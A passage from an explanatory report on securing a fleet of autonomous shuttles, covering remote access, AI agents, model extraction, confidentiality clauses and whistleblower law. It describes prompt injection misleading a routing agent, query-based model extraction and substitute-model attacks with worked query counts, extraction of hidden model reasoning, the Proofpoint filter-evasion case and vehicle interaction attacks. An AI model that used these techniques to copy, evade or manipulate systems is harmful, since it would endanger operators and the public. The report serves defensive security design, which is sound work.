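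| Control room, after a suspected break-in | Rejects its routes, drives to the nearest safe place and waits | Technicians recover the shuttles by hand |

If the company made every shuttle halt the moment it lost its link, anyone able to disrupt the mobile network could strand 40 vehicles across the town, perhaps blocking an ambulance. But nobody could help a shuttle that got stuck, or warn it of a closed road, if it were allowed to drive all day without a link. Driving to the next stop is a reasonable compromise on a bus route, though it would not suit every machine. An infusion pump may need to keep delivering its current dose for hours without a network, while a crane should probably put its load down.

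Operators need a separate plan for login service failures, because the service can fail while the link still works. MeriTalk reported from a conference in December 2026 that Justin Chin of Ping Identity, which sells login software, recommended registering contractors locally in advance so that they keep access when a system is cut off. The shuttles' stored list of valid cards serves the same purpose.

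After a suspected break-in, someone has to decide whether to disconnect the control room. CISA wants the emergency plan to state when to disconnect a system and who may do it, because cutting the connection can cause an accident. Disconnecting is much easier if people can run the machines without the control room. Most of the water utilities targeted by cyberattacks kept operating by hand, according to WaterWorld's *Cyberattacks targeting U.S. water systems prompt renewed focus on utility cybersecurity*.

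The shuttle company would find this harder. With six technicians who each need 20 minutes per vehicle, recovering 40 shuttles would take more than two hours. In their December 2025 joint principles on AI in industrial systems, CISA and its partner agencies warn that staff who rely on AI may lose the manual skills they need when it fails. They ask operators to ensure that any process using AI can go back to conventional automation or manual control. The company should practise recovering shuttles as well as writing down the procedure.

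### What a remote assistant may command

In remote assistance, a person responds to a request from the vehicle, such as one for permission to pass a van, and the vehicle does the steering and braking, whereas in remote driving the person steers and brakes over the network.

Delay matters much more in remote driving than in remote assistance. At 30 km/h, a shuttle travels 2.5 metres during a delay of 0.3 seconds, so a remote driver who brakes for a pedestrian brakes 2.5 metres late even with perfect reflexes. A remote driver also needs direct control of the shuttle's movement, so anyone who stole the driver's account would have that control too. A stolen assistant's account would only let the thief suggest routes, which the shuttle then checks.

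The company may still want remote driving occasionally, such as to clear a level crossing after a sensor fails. The same limits should apply to it as to the supervisor's override. Once the shuttle is clear of the rails, it should stop if the link drops for half a second. At a walking pace of 5 km/h, it would move about 0.7 metres in that time.

Where assistants work also affects security. In a control room, an intruder must get through the door as well as steal a card, and colleagues can see who is at each desk. CISA notes that physical access often serves as a second factor in industrial systems. Working from home removes that protection, and the employer cannot see who else is in the room. Letting assistants view shuttles from home but command them only from the control room would keep most of the convenience.

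Contracting the work out to another country adds security and safety concerns. The December 2025 principles tell operators to find out how AI vendors use their data, especially through offshore access, and warn that companies based abroad may have to obey their own governments' directions. The principles address data, but the concern is stronger for people who can move vehicles. Greater distance may also add delay, and an assistant who has never seen the town will need training on its roads. Regulators have good reason to ask about these arrangements, since after a crash they will want to interview the person who approved the route.

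### Suppliers who need to get in

The supplier needs remote access to diagnose faults and deliver new versions of the driving model. The NSA's Siemens advisory warns that when service providers or system integrators (firms that assemble and connect industrial equipment) have remote access to controllers, the owners may not realise that their systems are exposed. The operator's first job is therefore to find every remote connection, including any old modem that an installer left in place.

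It can then close those routes and have the supplier connect through the same intermediary host as everyone else. Walid Dimachkie of Appgate, which sells remote-access products, suggested at the December conference that agencies assume their contractors' devices are compromised. As MeriTalk reported, he recommended routing vendor sessions through an intermediary, monitoring and recording them, and being able to end them immediately. He also wants the system to enter passwords automatically without showing them to the contractor. An engineer who never sees a password cannot reuse it after changing jobs, and malware on the engineer's laptop cannot capture it from keystrokes.

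Appgate has a commercial interest in this advice, but it closely matches CISA's zero trust guide, which says operators often use time-limited access to restrict vendors to specific maintenance windows. For example, the supplier might request two hours on a Tuesday night to investigate a camera fault on shuttle 9. A technician approves the request and watches the session. Access ends when the two hours are up, even if the supplier's engineer forgets to log out.

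Having a technician watch a remote session helps only if the technician can tell a normal command from a strange one and has the authority to end the session. Ending it must also be safe, even halfway through a model update. The shuttle should therefore store the new model separately and keep using the old one until it has checked the whole new file.

Attackers can also get in through a genuine supplier, and CISA notes that some have compromised trusted vendors' software updates. The supplier's server should therefore have no standing permission to install anything on a shuttle. It can deliver a signed file to a holding area, where the release engineer and safety engineer test and approve it, and the shuttles can then collect it from the company. Both approvals are needed because the supplier's signature shows where the file came from, not whether that version passed the company's tests.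 After approval, the company should still update one shuttle first, then a few, then the rest, because a bad model can pass every check made before installation.

These arrangements are much easier to negotiate before buying the equipment. CISA and its partners advise operators to ask whether a vendor's AI can work on site without constant access to the vendor's cloud. They also want contracts to specify when the operator can switch off AI features. If the shuttles' model needs a permanent connection to the supplier, the company cannot safely close that connection during an attack.

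### Software agents with accounts

Some remote users are AI agents, which are software that can make decisions and take actions on its own. The shuttle company might use one to read requests for help, rank them by urgency and draft a route for each. The agent would need an account to see the requests, and the company would have to decide what else that account could do.

According to the December 2025 principles, large language models, which many agents use, almost certainly should not make safety decisions in industrial systems because they can produce plausible but false answers. The principles also advise limiting AI's active control of equipment unless a human is involved. The agent can therefore draft a route, but a human assistant has to approve it.

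The same document recommends that logs record an AI system under an identity distinct from those of ordinary users and machines. Letting the agent work through a human assistant's account would require no new permissions, but after a collision, the log would attribute to the assistant an action she might never have seen.

Multi-factor authentication does not transfer well to software. An agent has no fingerprint, and a PIN stored on the same server as its key adds nothing, because whoever steals one will steal both. The company can instead keep the key in a chip that does not allow it to be copied out, issue permissions that last only minutes, and limit how many requests the agent can make. Limits that would annoy a person hardly hinder an agent, and a sudden rush of requests is a useful warning.

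Authentication doesn't help if the agent itself is misled. A prompt injection in a passenger's message or on a sign in a camera picture could mislead it, and its login would still be genuine. The shuttles are protected because the agent has no permission to command them. CISA and its partners recommend sending data out of the industrial network to the AI system rather than giving the AI permanent access to the network, so the company can send the agent copies of camera pictures and requests without connecting it to the vehicles.

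Human approval protects less than it appears to. If the agent drafts 200 routes in an eight-hour shift, the assistant gets one every 2.4 minutes, and after a few weeks of good drafts she may approve them almost without looking. The company can test for this by occasionally inserting a draft it knows is wrong, with a safeguard that keeps the draft from reaching a shuttle. If assistants approve many of these drafts, the company should slow the agent down or have people plan the routes again.

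## Limiting what access to the system reveals

A thief can steal an assistant's card, and a supplier's engineer can misuse a session the company approved. The IET therefore wants operators to limit how much anyone can learn from unauthorised access. For the shuttle company, this means designing every screen, file and message assuming that the wrong person will eventually read it.

| Where information leaks | What an outsider might learn | Who has a good reason to see it |
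|---|---|---|
| Confidence scores | How close the model came to a different decision | Safety engineer |
| Error messages | Which limit stopped the shuttle, and perhaps by how much | Remote assistant, technician |
| Explanations | Which inputs the model relied on | Safety engineer, crash investigator |
| Logs | How the shuttle responded to thousands of past situations | Auditor, crash investigator |
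| Configuration files | The operating limits as exact numbers, and how the software prepares camera images | Technician |
| Update packages | The driving model itself | Release engineer |
| Discarded hardware | Any of the above | Nobody, once the company has archived what it needs |

Logs and update packages are more useful to an attacker than they look. A log pairs each situation with the shuttle's response, so someone who copies it may not need to query the model. An update package may name the public model that the supplier started from. The NCSC warns that an attacker who knows this can develop an attack on another model built from the same public one, then try it on the private model.

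### How queries become a copy

In model extraction, an attacker sends inputs to a model, records the outputs and trains a copy on the pairs. *Informationally Compressive Anonymization* (2026) distinguishes this from stealing the model file. Encrypting the file does not prevent extraction, because the attacker only needs to send inputs and see the outputs.

An attacker who has a copy of the system can test thousands of inputs on it in private, then try only the successful ones on a real shuttle. Every failed attempt to confuse a real shuttle's cameras happens in the street, leaves a log entry and may bring a technician. Some inputs that fool the copy also fool the original. *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (2026) describes work from 2017 in which researchers trained a substitute for an image classifier from its outputs, then used the substitute to craft misleading inputs that could transfer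 to other models.

The same history distinguishes a copy's accuracy, which is how well it matches the original on ordinary inputs, from its fidelity, which also covers inputs designed to mislead. Accuracy is enough for a competitor who wants a cheap driving model, but the person rehearsing a crash needs fidelity so that the copy makes the same mistakes as the shuttle.

### What a query limit buys

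Suppose an intruder gains access to a test interface that shows whether a shuttle would set off in given conditions. He wants to find the minimum visibility it requires, which lies somewhere between 0 and 100 metres. He tests 50 metres first, and the result shows which half of the range to search next. Each query halves the range, so ten queries narrow it by a factor of 1,024 (2¹⁰), to about 10 centimetres. Finding fifty independent thresholds this precisely takes about 500 queries, so a limit of 100 queries a day would spread the search over five days.

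Tightening the limit to 10 queries a day extends this to 50 days, but an intruder with ten accounts can bring it back to five. Greater precision requires few extra queries, since finding a threshold to one part in a million takes only 20. More informative answers remove most of the protection. If the refusal reads "visibility 13 metres below minimum", the intruder needs only one query per threshold and can use the ten accounts to find all 50 within a day.

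The sum assumes that the thresholds are fixed and do not affect one another. If the visibility limit also depends on speed and rainfall, and the intruder tries ten values of each, he has 100 combinations to search and needs about 1,000 queries for that limit alone. Either way, the delay helps only if an engineer checks the query log before the intruder finishes. With a five-day delay, a check every morning leaves plenty of time to respond, but a monthly check would probably come too late.

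Explanations can reveal a model even faster than scores can. A counterfactual explanation states the smallest change that would have altered a decision, such as "the shuttle would have gone if the fog had been slightly thinner". In *Linear Model Extraction via Factual and Counterfactual Queries*, Otto, Kurtz and colleagues (2026) studied models that compare a weighted sum of their inputs with a threshold. They showed that a single counterfactual can reveal the entire model if the system measures the size of a change in certain ways.

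When distance is measured in a straight line, the shortest route from a point to a flat boundary meets it at a right angle, so one answer gives both a point on the boundary and the direction the boundary faces. With distance measures that have corners, such as the sum of the changes to each input, the number of queries needed to locate the boundary grows in proportion to the number of inputs. A driving model is far more complex than this, but a scoring rule that decides whether to suspend the service might be this simple.

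### Query counts for larger models

Confidence scores also make models easier to copy. In 2016, Tramèr and colleagues showed that many commercial prediction services revealed enough information, including confidence values, for attackers to copy simple models efficiently, as *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) recounts. Hiding the scores means an attacker needs more queries, though *Informationally Compressive Anonymization* notes that labels alone can still be enough to copy a model.

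Nobody can use a sum like the one above to work out how many queries an attack on a large model needs. *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good* (2025) distinguishes this number from the query budget, which is the number of queries an attacker can make. A rate limit reduces only the budget, so it stops an attack only if the budget falls below the number of queries the attack needs.

*Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* (2026) tested four ways of copying a large language model with budgets from 100 to 10,000 queries. More queries did not reliably produce a better copy. As the budget grew from 100 queries, one method's copies stayed about as capable, another's improved slightly, and the other two methods' copies got worse. At 10,000 queries, the first two methods' copies had much lower fidelity. An operator therefore cannot use these results to set a safe query limit.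 At 100 queries a day, an attacker would use up the smallest budget in one day and the largest in 100. The results are also for text, and a model that interprets camera images may behave differently.

Commercial copying happens on a far larger scale. The AI company Anthropic, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), accused three Chinese laboratories of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. Distillation means training one model on another's outputs. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Says Chinese AI Firms Used 16 Million Claude Queries* (2026) attributes over 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek.

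With a limit of 100 queries a day, one account would need more than 350 years to make 13 million queries. But 16 million exchanges spread over 24,000 accounts is about 670 per account, which the same limit would have delayed by only a week. Price may not be much of an obstacle either. *Attackers Can Do Better* (2025) estimated that the $360,000 cost of one earlier research attack would have paid for more than 300 million queries.

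Rate limits can therefore protect a large model from someone with one or two accounts, and give the company time to catch a slower search. They cannot keep a handful of fixed thresholds secret for long, and they fail against anyone who can create accounts freely. The shuttle company can prevent the latter because it issues every account itself, to people it has met, but rate limits cannot stop someone from learning about the system by watching the shuttles from the kerb.

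### The Proofpoint case

The NCSC cites an attack on an email filter as an example of what people can do with information that a system reveals. Proofpoint, an email security company, put its filter's scores in the hidden header of each message. Researchers at Silent Break Security collected messages and their scores, trained a copy of the filter and studied it offline to find what raised or lowered a score. According to PromptRiskDB's *ProofPoint Evasion*, the researchers then wrote malicious emails that got past the live system. AVID (2023), a database of AI vulnerabilities, traces the work to a talk at the DerbyCon security conference in 2019.

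Proofpoint's *Response to CVE-2019-20634* (2020) disputes how much the flaw mattered. The company rated its severity 3.7 out of 10. It said that the copied engine detected only spam, not viruses, and that the score was an interim one that did not directly determine what was blocked. It also said that it updated its spam rules every five minutes and that most customers also used a newer engine, which the technique could not copy. Proofpoint had an obvious interest in playing down the flaw, but its points are specific, and the case was a demonstration by researchers rather than a criminal campaign.

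Outsiders could obtain the model's scores from bounce messages, the automatic replies that report a failed delivery. Proofpoint told customers that they could remove the scores without making the filter less effective. Customers mostly used the scores to see scoring results in other software.

The shuttle company could remove unneeded scores as easily as Proofpoint, but it could not update its model as quickly. Testing a new driving model takes time, so a copy of the model made in January may still match the one the shuttles use in March.

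### Coarser outputs and separate views

The NCSC wants a model to return by default only the answer that its users or other software need. It treats access to more detailed output as a permission that depends on the user's role, and suggests giving less trusted users summaries, graphs, rounded values or slower access.

A remote assistant might see a proposed route marked "clear", "uncertain" or "blocked". The technician sees exact sensor readings for the shuttle in her bay, and the safety engineer sees the raw scores. If the shuttle rejects a route, the assistant learns that an obstacle is too close, but not by how many centimetres. She can still choose another route, while someone who has stolen her account learns less from each rejection. The intruder also has few chances to test routes, since a command session opens only when a shuttle signals that it needs help.

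Showing less detail makes faults harder for people to notice, which the NCSC acknowledges in asking operators to leave room for "sanity checking". Suppose a camera slowly slips out of alignment and the model's confidence falls from 95% to 70% over a month. An assistant who saw the scores might ask why they were falling, but would have no reason to if the system showed only "clear" every day. The company can compensate by having software track the scores and alert a technician when they drift.

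Hiding an output from users does not always prevent them from obtaining it. OpenAI withholds the intermediate reasoning that its models generate before answering, partly because it is good data for training a copy of the model. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* reports an internal test in which simulated attackers recovered this reasoning in 54.0% of attempts against GPT-6 Astra and in 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra with newer safeguards. If the shuttle company's software agent writes out its reasoning before drafting a route, the company should test whether someone can extract that text.

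### Monitoring queries

Many attacks involve querying the system repeatedly, often much faster than an ordinary user would. The NCSC advises operators to decide in advance what normal inputs look like, record anything unusual and have someone review the records regularly. Operators usually respond by throttling the account, which means the system answers it more slowly.

There is some evidence that monitoring works at scale. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) estimates that new methods, including software that detects extraction attempts, cut the data that copiers harvested by around 90 to 99%. The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks* reports the company's claim that the software's false-positive rate is below 0.1%. That term usually refers to the share of legitimate requests wrongly flagged, but here it may mean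 the share of detections that are wrong. These are the company's own early figures. Anthropic also acknowledged that the measures meant turning away significant revenue, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude*.

For the shuttles, wrongly flagged requests matter more than lost revenue. If staff make 2,000 legitimate requests a day, an error rate of 0.1% means two are wrongly flagged each day. A chatbot user can rephrase a blocked question, but an assistant with a shuttle stuck across a tram line may not have time. Heavy use is normal on bad days, when snow could push an assistant past 100 queries before noon. The company should throttle the test interface and the supplier's diagnostic tools, but unusual use of the live controls should only raise an alert. The stop command should have no limit at all.

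A safety-critical system should refuse a suspicious request openly rather than answer it falsely. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (NSA, CISA and FBI, 2026) advises AI companies to subtly alter their chatbots' answers to users suspected of copying their models, so that a model trained on those answers performs worse. This defence would be dangerous in the shuttle system. If the system wrongly suspected a technician and altered her calibration readings, she could follow them correctly and still misalign a camera.

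### Encrypting stored files

The company should encrypt updates, configuration files and logs so that no one can read them without the key. Updates need encryption even though the supplier signs them, because a signature does not stop anyone from reading the file. The files should be encrypted both on the shuttles and on technicians' laptops, which are easier to steal.

A shuttle has to decrypt its own model to drive, so the key must be somewhere on board. A chip that does not release the key protects the model on a stolen storage drive, but gives less protection if someone steals the whole computer and can switch it on. Each shuttle should have its own decryption key, as with login keys.

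The main drawback for legitimate users is that they may lose access. A technician may be unable to read the logs of a shuttle whose computer has failed, and after a crash investigators will need those logs quickly. The company can keep a second copy of each key offline and require two people to retrieve it. It should also check that the copies work before they are needed.

### Retired shuttles and replaced parts

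Query limits don't restrict someone who owns the machine. If a buyer gets a discarded driving computer running and it can process 20 camera images a second, it can answer the 500 queries from the threshold sum in 25 seconds. The IET gives the example of a "version 1" system, or its parts, being sold on eBay, which could put newer versions at risk if they share some of its design.

The hardware may also hold recordings of passengers' faces, maps of the depot and the supplier's intellectual property. The NCSC notes that attackers can sometimes work out from a model whether a particular item was in its training data, or reconstruct parts of that data, so the model can reveal information even if the hardware holds no recordings.

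The company may have to explain a decision that a shuttle made years earlier, so it should not wipe everything at once. The NCSC advises operators to consider how long they might need to explain such decisions, and whether they would need the logs, the model or the training data. The company should archive the logs and one copy of each model version used to carry passengers, and check that no investigation or legal claim requires the original hardware. It can then revoke the shuttle's certificates and wipe its storage. If the company encrypted the drive from the start, destroying every copy of the key makes the contents unreadable in seconds. If a drive is too badly damaged to wipe and was never encrypted, the company should destroy it physically.

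Most discarded parts will come from repairs rather than retired vehicles. A technician who replaces a faulty computer may post the old one back to the manufacturer under warranty, with the model and a month of camera footage still on it. The company needs to wipe these parts too, but wiping may erase the evidence the manufacturer needs to find the fault. In that case, the company can copy the relevant logs to the manufacturer over a secure connection, or send the computer by tracked courier under a contract that requires the manufacturer to wipe it afterwards. Wiping also lowers the resale value of a retired shuttle, because the shuttle can no longer drive itself.

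## Confidentiality duties of personnel

A technician who leaves the shuttle company still knows roughly how far a camera can slip before the model starts missing pedestrians. The company can revoke her card and wipe drives, but it has to rely on her discretion to keep that knowledge secret. She is more likely to be discreet if she knows what is secret, understands why, and does not think her silence is putting somebody in danger.

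The IET recommends choosing operations and maintenance staff carefully and training them in the consequences of doing the work badly. It treats confidentiality agreements as a backup, to use where required. This order is right because an agreement mostly helps the company after a leak, when an attacker may already have the information.

### Setting up the duty

The company first has to decide what is confidential. If it followed the IET literally and made every detail of the system strictly confidential, a technician would break the rule by telling a passenger that the shuttles don't run in fog, and staff would soon stop taking the rule seriously.

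It would be better to divide information into three classes: what anyone may know, such as that service stops in thick fog; what all employees may know, such as the depot's routine procedures; and what only named roles may know, such as detection rates, network diagrams and unfixed faults. Each restricted item needs an owner, who decides which roles need it and when to review whether it should stay restricted. Login permissions control what a person can open, but the need-to-know list also covers what colleagues may tell each other.

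Vetting should match the harm a person could do. The NCSC applies this rule to data labellers, and it also works for other staff. A release engineer helps put new models on all 40 shuttles, so the company might check her identity, her work history and, where the law allows, her criminal record. A cleaner who never sees a screen needs fewer checks. Vetting at hiring cannot detect a grievance that begins three years later, so the company should repeat the checks for the riskiest roles.

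The supplier may hire hundreds of labellers through an agency abroad and be unable to vet them properly. In that case, it can have three people label each image independently and accept the majority answer, so that one dishonest labeller cannot change a label. Advice on "difficult cases" in the labelling instructions may reveal which objects the model confuses, so each labeller should get only the instructions for their own batch.

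Communications staff are easily overlooked because they do not operate the system. The NCSC wants everyone involved in releasing information to the public, including non-technical staff, to know which material needs a security review and how to get one. A press officer promoting a new sensor might publish the distance beyond which it cannot detect cyclists. A recruiter might reveal in a job advert which public model the supplier started from.

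Briefings should explain the reasons for secrecy, since people apply a rule better in unfamiliar situations if they know its purpose. Briefings should also cover what staff may say, so that a technician does not, for example, refuse to tell a firefighter how to immobilise a shuttle.

A confidentiality agreement with the supplier does not automatically bind the supplier's engineers or its labelling agency. The contract should therefore require the supplier to impose the same duty on everyone who receives the information, and the company should still share only what each job needs.

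When someone leaves and the company closes their access, it should also collect their papers and devices and remind them what remains confidential. It should not ask them to accept new restrictions at that point, especially in exchange for money they have already earned.

### Contracts and statutes

A contract binds only the people who agree to it. If a technician tells her brother about a fault and he posts it online, the company has no agreement with him to enforce. The company also decides what to call confidential, so it can use the label to hide information that is merely embarrassing. A statute can bind people who never signed anything, and it can require the government to justify each restriction.

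The United States has two well-developed examples. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA) controls Sensitive Security Information (SSI), and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) controls Safeguards Information.

| | Sensitive Security Information | Safeguards Information |
|---|---|---|
| What it covers | Security plans, vulnerability assessments, details of security measures, test results from screening equipment | Security plans, alarm layouts, guard procedures, locations of some vital equipment, some engineering and safety analyses |
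| Who may receive it | People the regulation covers who need to know; TSA may also require a background check | People who need to know, have had an FBI criminal-records check and are trustworthy and reliable; some occupations are exempt from the checks |
| Penalty | Civil penalties, orders to retrieve the information or stop disclosing it, and discipline for federal employees | Civil penalties; for wilful breaches, a fine of up to $5,000, up to two years in prison, or both |

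TSA's *49 CFR 1520*, the agency's copy of the regulation on sensitive security information (SSI), covers contractors, job applicants, trainees and former staff as well as current employees. Anyone it covers who learns of a leak must report it promptly. Under TSA's guidance page, *Sensitive Security Information*, operators may share SSI with vendors who need it, but only the information relevant to their work. The vendors then have the same legal duty to protect it.

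The size of a fine for leaking SSI is hard to establish. The Department of Homeland Security's *Civil Monetary Penalty Adjustments for Inflation* (2025) sets a maximum of $17,062 per violation for individuals under most aviation-security rules, but does not specify whether that figure applies to SSI.

The U.S. Code's *Title 42* applies civil penalties to anyone who breaks the rules on Safeguards Information, whether or not they hold a nuclear licence. A separate section of the same title sets the criminal penalties, which rise to 20 years in prison and a $20,000 fine for someone who intends to injure the United States or help a foreign nation.

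The detailed rules depend on the type of site. The federal regulation *§ 73.21 Protection of Safeguards Information* (eCFR) applies one set to power reactors, fuel plants and several other facilities, and another to certain smaller reactors. According to FindLaw, the second set has the same basic conditions for access as the first: a need to know, a criminal-records check and evidence of trustworthiness.

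The nuclear statute also limits secrecy. The NRC may impose only the minimum restrictions needed to protect public health and safety or national security. It must find that disclosure could reasonably be expected to do significant harm by making theft, diversion or sabotage significantly more likely. The IET's "could lead to" wording would not meet this test. The NRC must also justify new restrictions to Congress, and courts can review its decisions.

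Private operators could borrow several details from both regimes. The eCFR's *§ 73.22 Protection of Safeguards Information* protects alarm layouts only if the public cannot easily discern them. By that standard, the shuttle company could not treat the fact that its vehicles stop for pedestrians as a secret. The nuclear rule also protects uncorrected weaknesses in a security system, but allows disclosure of corrected ones after an assessment that considers the effect on similar sites. Under the SSI rule, TSA withholds certain details of an airport's security violations for 12 months and then releases most of them.

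Both regimes can apply to AI, though neither was written for AI in general. The SSI rule explicitly includes test results from screening equipment and information used by automated screening systems. The rate at which an AI system misses weapons in baggage is likely to be SSI. The nuclear rule could cover a safety analysis of an AI controller if publishing the analysis would make sabotage significantly more likely.

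An American shuttle operator's depot security plan might count as SSI, since the regulation covers some surface transport. The shuttles' fog limit probably would not, because it comes from safety testing rather than security work. Most operators of safety-critical AI therefore have to rely on contracts to protect this kind of information.

Staff can also leak information by entering it into AI tools. They may process Safeguards Information only on a computer not connected to any network that unauthorised people can use, unless the NRC approves another system. Pasting a guard procedure into an ordinary online chatbot would break that rule. The shuttle company needs its own rule, because a technician could easily paste a restricted fault report into a chatbot to get a summary.

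### What an agreement cannot forbid

Each country has its own definition of the protected disclosures that override such agreements.

In Britain, section 43J of the Employment Rights Act 1996 voids a term in a worker's agreement to the extent that it purports to prevent a protected disclosure. The worker must reasonably believe that the disclosure is in the public interest and tends to show one of several kinds of wrongdoing or danger, including danger to someone's health or safety. The requirements are lightest for telling the employer. Telling a regulator requires somewhat more confidence in the facts, and going public requires more still. A disclosure does not qualify if making it is a crime.

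The EU's Whistleblower Directive protects contractors, suppliers' staff, former workers and job applicants as well as employees, and no agreement can waive its protections. Article 87 of the AI Act applies the directive to reports of breaches of the Act. Reports of dangers that do not break any rule may not be covered. For example, a technician who reports that a legally compliant shuttle frightens horses into traffic may have to rely on national law.

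American whistleblower protection varies by industry. Separate statutes protect rail workers and public transport workers who report safety hazards, and section 211 of the Energy Reorganization Act protects nuclear workers. NRC rules also forbid employment agreements that would discourage staff from taking safety concerns to the commission. These laws mainly protect reports to employers and officials, so a nuclear worker with Safeguards Information should take it to the NRC rather than the press.

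The secrecy regimes themselves permit some official access to protected information. The Safeguards statute does not authorise withholding information from the congressional committees entitled to it, and the SSI rule allows TSA to give such committees SSI. Government employees also have a need to know SSI if they require it for official duties.

California's SB 53, passed in 2025, is specifically about AI but covers few people. It forbids developers of the largest AI models from using contracts to stop certain safety staff from reporting catastrophic risks to the authorities. The law defines these as risks that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident, so it would not help a technician who thinks a shuttle might kill one child.

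### OpenAI's exit agreements

In May 2024, the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign agreements that forbade them from ever criticising the company or revealing that the agreements existed. Employees who refused could lose their vested equity, a stake in the company that they had already earned and that was often very valuable. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had lost confidence in OpenAI's approach to safety, left without signing.

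A ban on criticism is much broader than a duty to keep secrets. It could stop a former employee from arguing, using only published information, that the company was neglecting safety. Criticism need not contain any technical detail, so banning it does not protect anyone from an attacker.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he was embarrassed by the provision. OpenAI then removed the non-disparagement clause from its standard exit papers and released former employees from it, except where both sides had promised not to criticise each other. In June, current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter asking the companies to abandon such agreements and let staff raise concerns with the public.

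The clause could have an effect without OpenAI taking back any equity. A former employee might suspect that a court would refuse to enforce it, but finding out could cost her most of her savings. A shuttle technician with a smaller final payment at stake might reason the same way. An operator should therefore remove unlawful or excessive terms from its agreements, even if it never intends to use them.

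### Three hard cases

Suppose a technician finds that a camera mount on her employer's shuttles works loose after about three months. She phones a friend who maintains the same model for another operator and tells him to check his. The call probably breaches her confidentiality agreement, and whistleblowing law may not protect it, because her friend is neither her employer nor a regulator. British law would be more likely to protect her if she told the supplier and reasonably believed that the fault was mainly the supplier's responsibility.

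Yet the technician's call to another operator may prevent a death. The IET notes that employees in Britain have a legal duty to take reasonable care for their own and others' safety. The company should have an authorised way to warn other operators, with a safety engineer sending urgent warnings the same day. "Check the camera mounts every month" is enough to prevent the accident, so the first call does not need to disclose exactly how much movement makes the model miss a pedestrian. If the technician revealed only the loose mount because no authorised route existed, the company should create one rather than punish her.

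In the second case, a shuttle hits a cyclist and an accident investigator asks the remote assistant what she saw before approving the route. She should answer fully and say how often she approves routes without looking closely. Her agreement should permit this without a manager's consent, since the manager's staffing decisions may have contributed to the accident. She may also want independent legal advice, because the company's lawyer represents the company.

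An impostor could claim to be an investigator, so the assistant should confirm the person's identity by calling the agency on its published number. If she needs to discuss restricted details, she should not withhold them from the investigation, but she can point them out and ask the investigator to consider leaving them out of the public report.

In the third and hardest case, an engineer reports that the driving model sometimes fails to detect wheelchair users at dusk. The company does nothing for four months, so she posts about the fault online.

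In Britain, her earlier report to her employer helps her case, but she must also reasonably believe that the information is substantially true, not be acting for personal gain, and show that going public was reasonable in the circumstances. Under the EU directive, even if her employer did not respond, she would normally have to report to the authorities before going public and give them time to act, often three months, unless the danger was imminent or there was a serious problem with the official route. In the United States, a public post would be riskier than a report to an official.

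What she posts also matters. "Do not assume the shuttle has seen you at dusk" warns the people in danger. Publishing test images and the light levels at which detection fails would add little to that warning, but it may help someone cause a crash and could make the disclosure harder to defend as reasonable. Withholding the warning to protect those details would leave wheelchair users in danger. The company could have avoided this choice by answering her report. It should give every safety report a named owner and a reply deadline, and tell staff how to reach the regulator if the reply is inadequate.

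### What a sound clause contains

A good confidentiality clause is narrow enough for staff to follow and clear enough that they do not need a lawyer to learn whether they can report a danger. For the shuttle company, it would:

- name the classes of confidential information and exclude anything already public or visible from the street;
- require contractors to pass the same duty, and the same exceptions, to their own staff;
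- set a date for ending or reviewing each restriction, including after the employee leaves;
- allow staff to give anyone in immediate danger the information they need to get to safety;
- allow reports to regulators, police and accident investigators, and any other protected disclosure, without notice to the company or its permission;
- leave staff free to criticise the company and to reveal that the agreement exists;
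- put no pay or shares that the employee has already earned at risk.

The exception for reporting should come directly after the duty of secrecy, in equally plain language: "You may report a danger to the regulator at any time, and you do not have to tell us first."

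## Cases in which known behaviour was exploited

A confidentiality clause can stop a technician from describing how a shuttle behaves, but a stranger can still learn some of this by watching one. Someone who has seen a shuttle stop for a person in the road has found a behaviour vulnerability, and can make the shuttle stop again wherever they like. Testing the IET's warning against real cases means asking what the adversary knew, how they learned it, what happened, and whether secrecy would have prevented it.

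### Two accounts of the problem

*Address Behaviour Vulnerabilities in the Next Generation of Autonomous Robots* (Colledanchise, 2021) describes "behavior threats", which exploit how a robot perceives and decides without altering its hardware or software. In one example, thieves put boxes in the path of a domestic robot carrying medicine home. The robot finds another route, as it should, and the thieves keep moving the boxes until it enters an alley where they can steal it.

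Colledanchise's category is wider than behaviour vulnerabilities. It includes misreadings, such as a security robot that mistakes a printed picture of a fire extinguisher for a real one. He tried the printout on a Google image-recognition service, which identified it as a fire extinguisher with 94% confidence. The category also includes accidents with no adversary, such as a voice-controlled car that drives a blind man to Manhattan, New York, instead of Manhattan, Kansas. However, most of his examples are invented, and the real attacks on robots that he lists are mainly beatings and vandalism.

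*Interaction Attacks as Deceitful Connected and Automated Vehicle Behaviour* (Fossa, Paparusso and Braghin, 2024) defines an interaction attack as one in which an automated vehicle manoeuvres so that another, working normally, drives itself into danger. The idea comes from Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, who described how a mongoose uses feints to tempt a snake into striking and leaving itself exposed.

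In a simulation, a car tried to overtake an attacker, which changed speed to keep it stuck in the oncoming lane. The overtaking car followed a fixed cycle of four seconds trying to get ahead and four trying to drop back. It escaped when the attacker could only react to what it had just done. When the attacker could anticipate each switch, the overtaking car was still trapped after 20 seconds, even though it could change its acceleration faster than the attacker could.

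This result supports the IET's assumption that knowledge lets an adversary cause failures he could not otherwise cause. But the researchers invented the rule for the test, and an adversary could learn a fixed four-second rhythm with a stopwatch. They also accept that prediction software could supply the timing.

Their account of deception, in which a machine is deceived when somebody causes its data to differ from the facts, fits the simulation less well. The trapped car measures the other car's position and speed correctly. Its error is the assumption that the other car is just trying to reach its destination, which better sensors would not correct.

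### Traffic cones in San Francisco

In July 2023, activists from Safe Street Rebel put traffic cones on the bonnets of driverless Waymo and Cruise taxis in San Francisco. The cars stopped and turned on their hazard lights. The group was protesting before a state commission voted on expanding both services.

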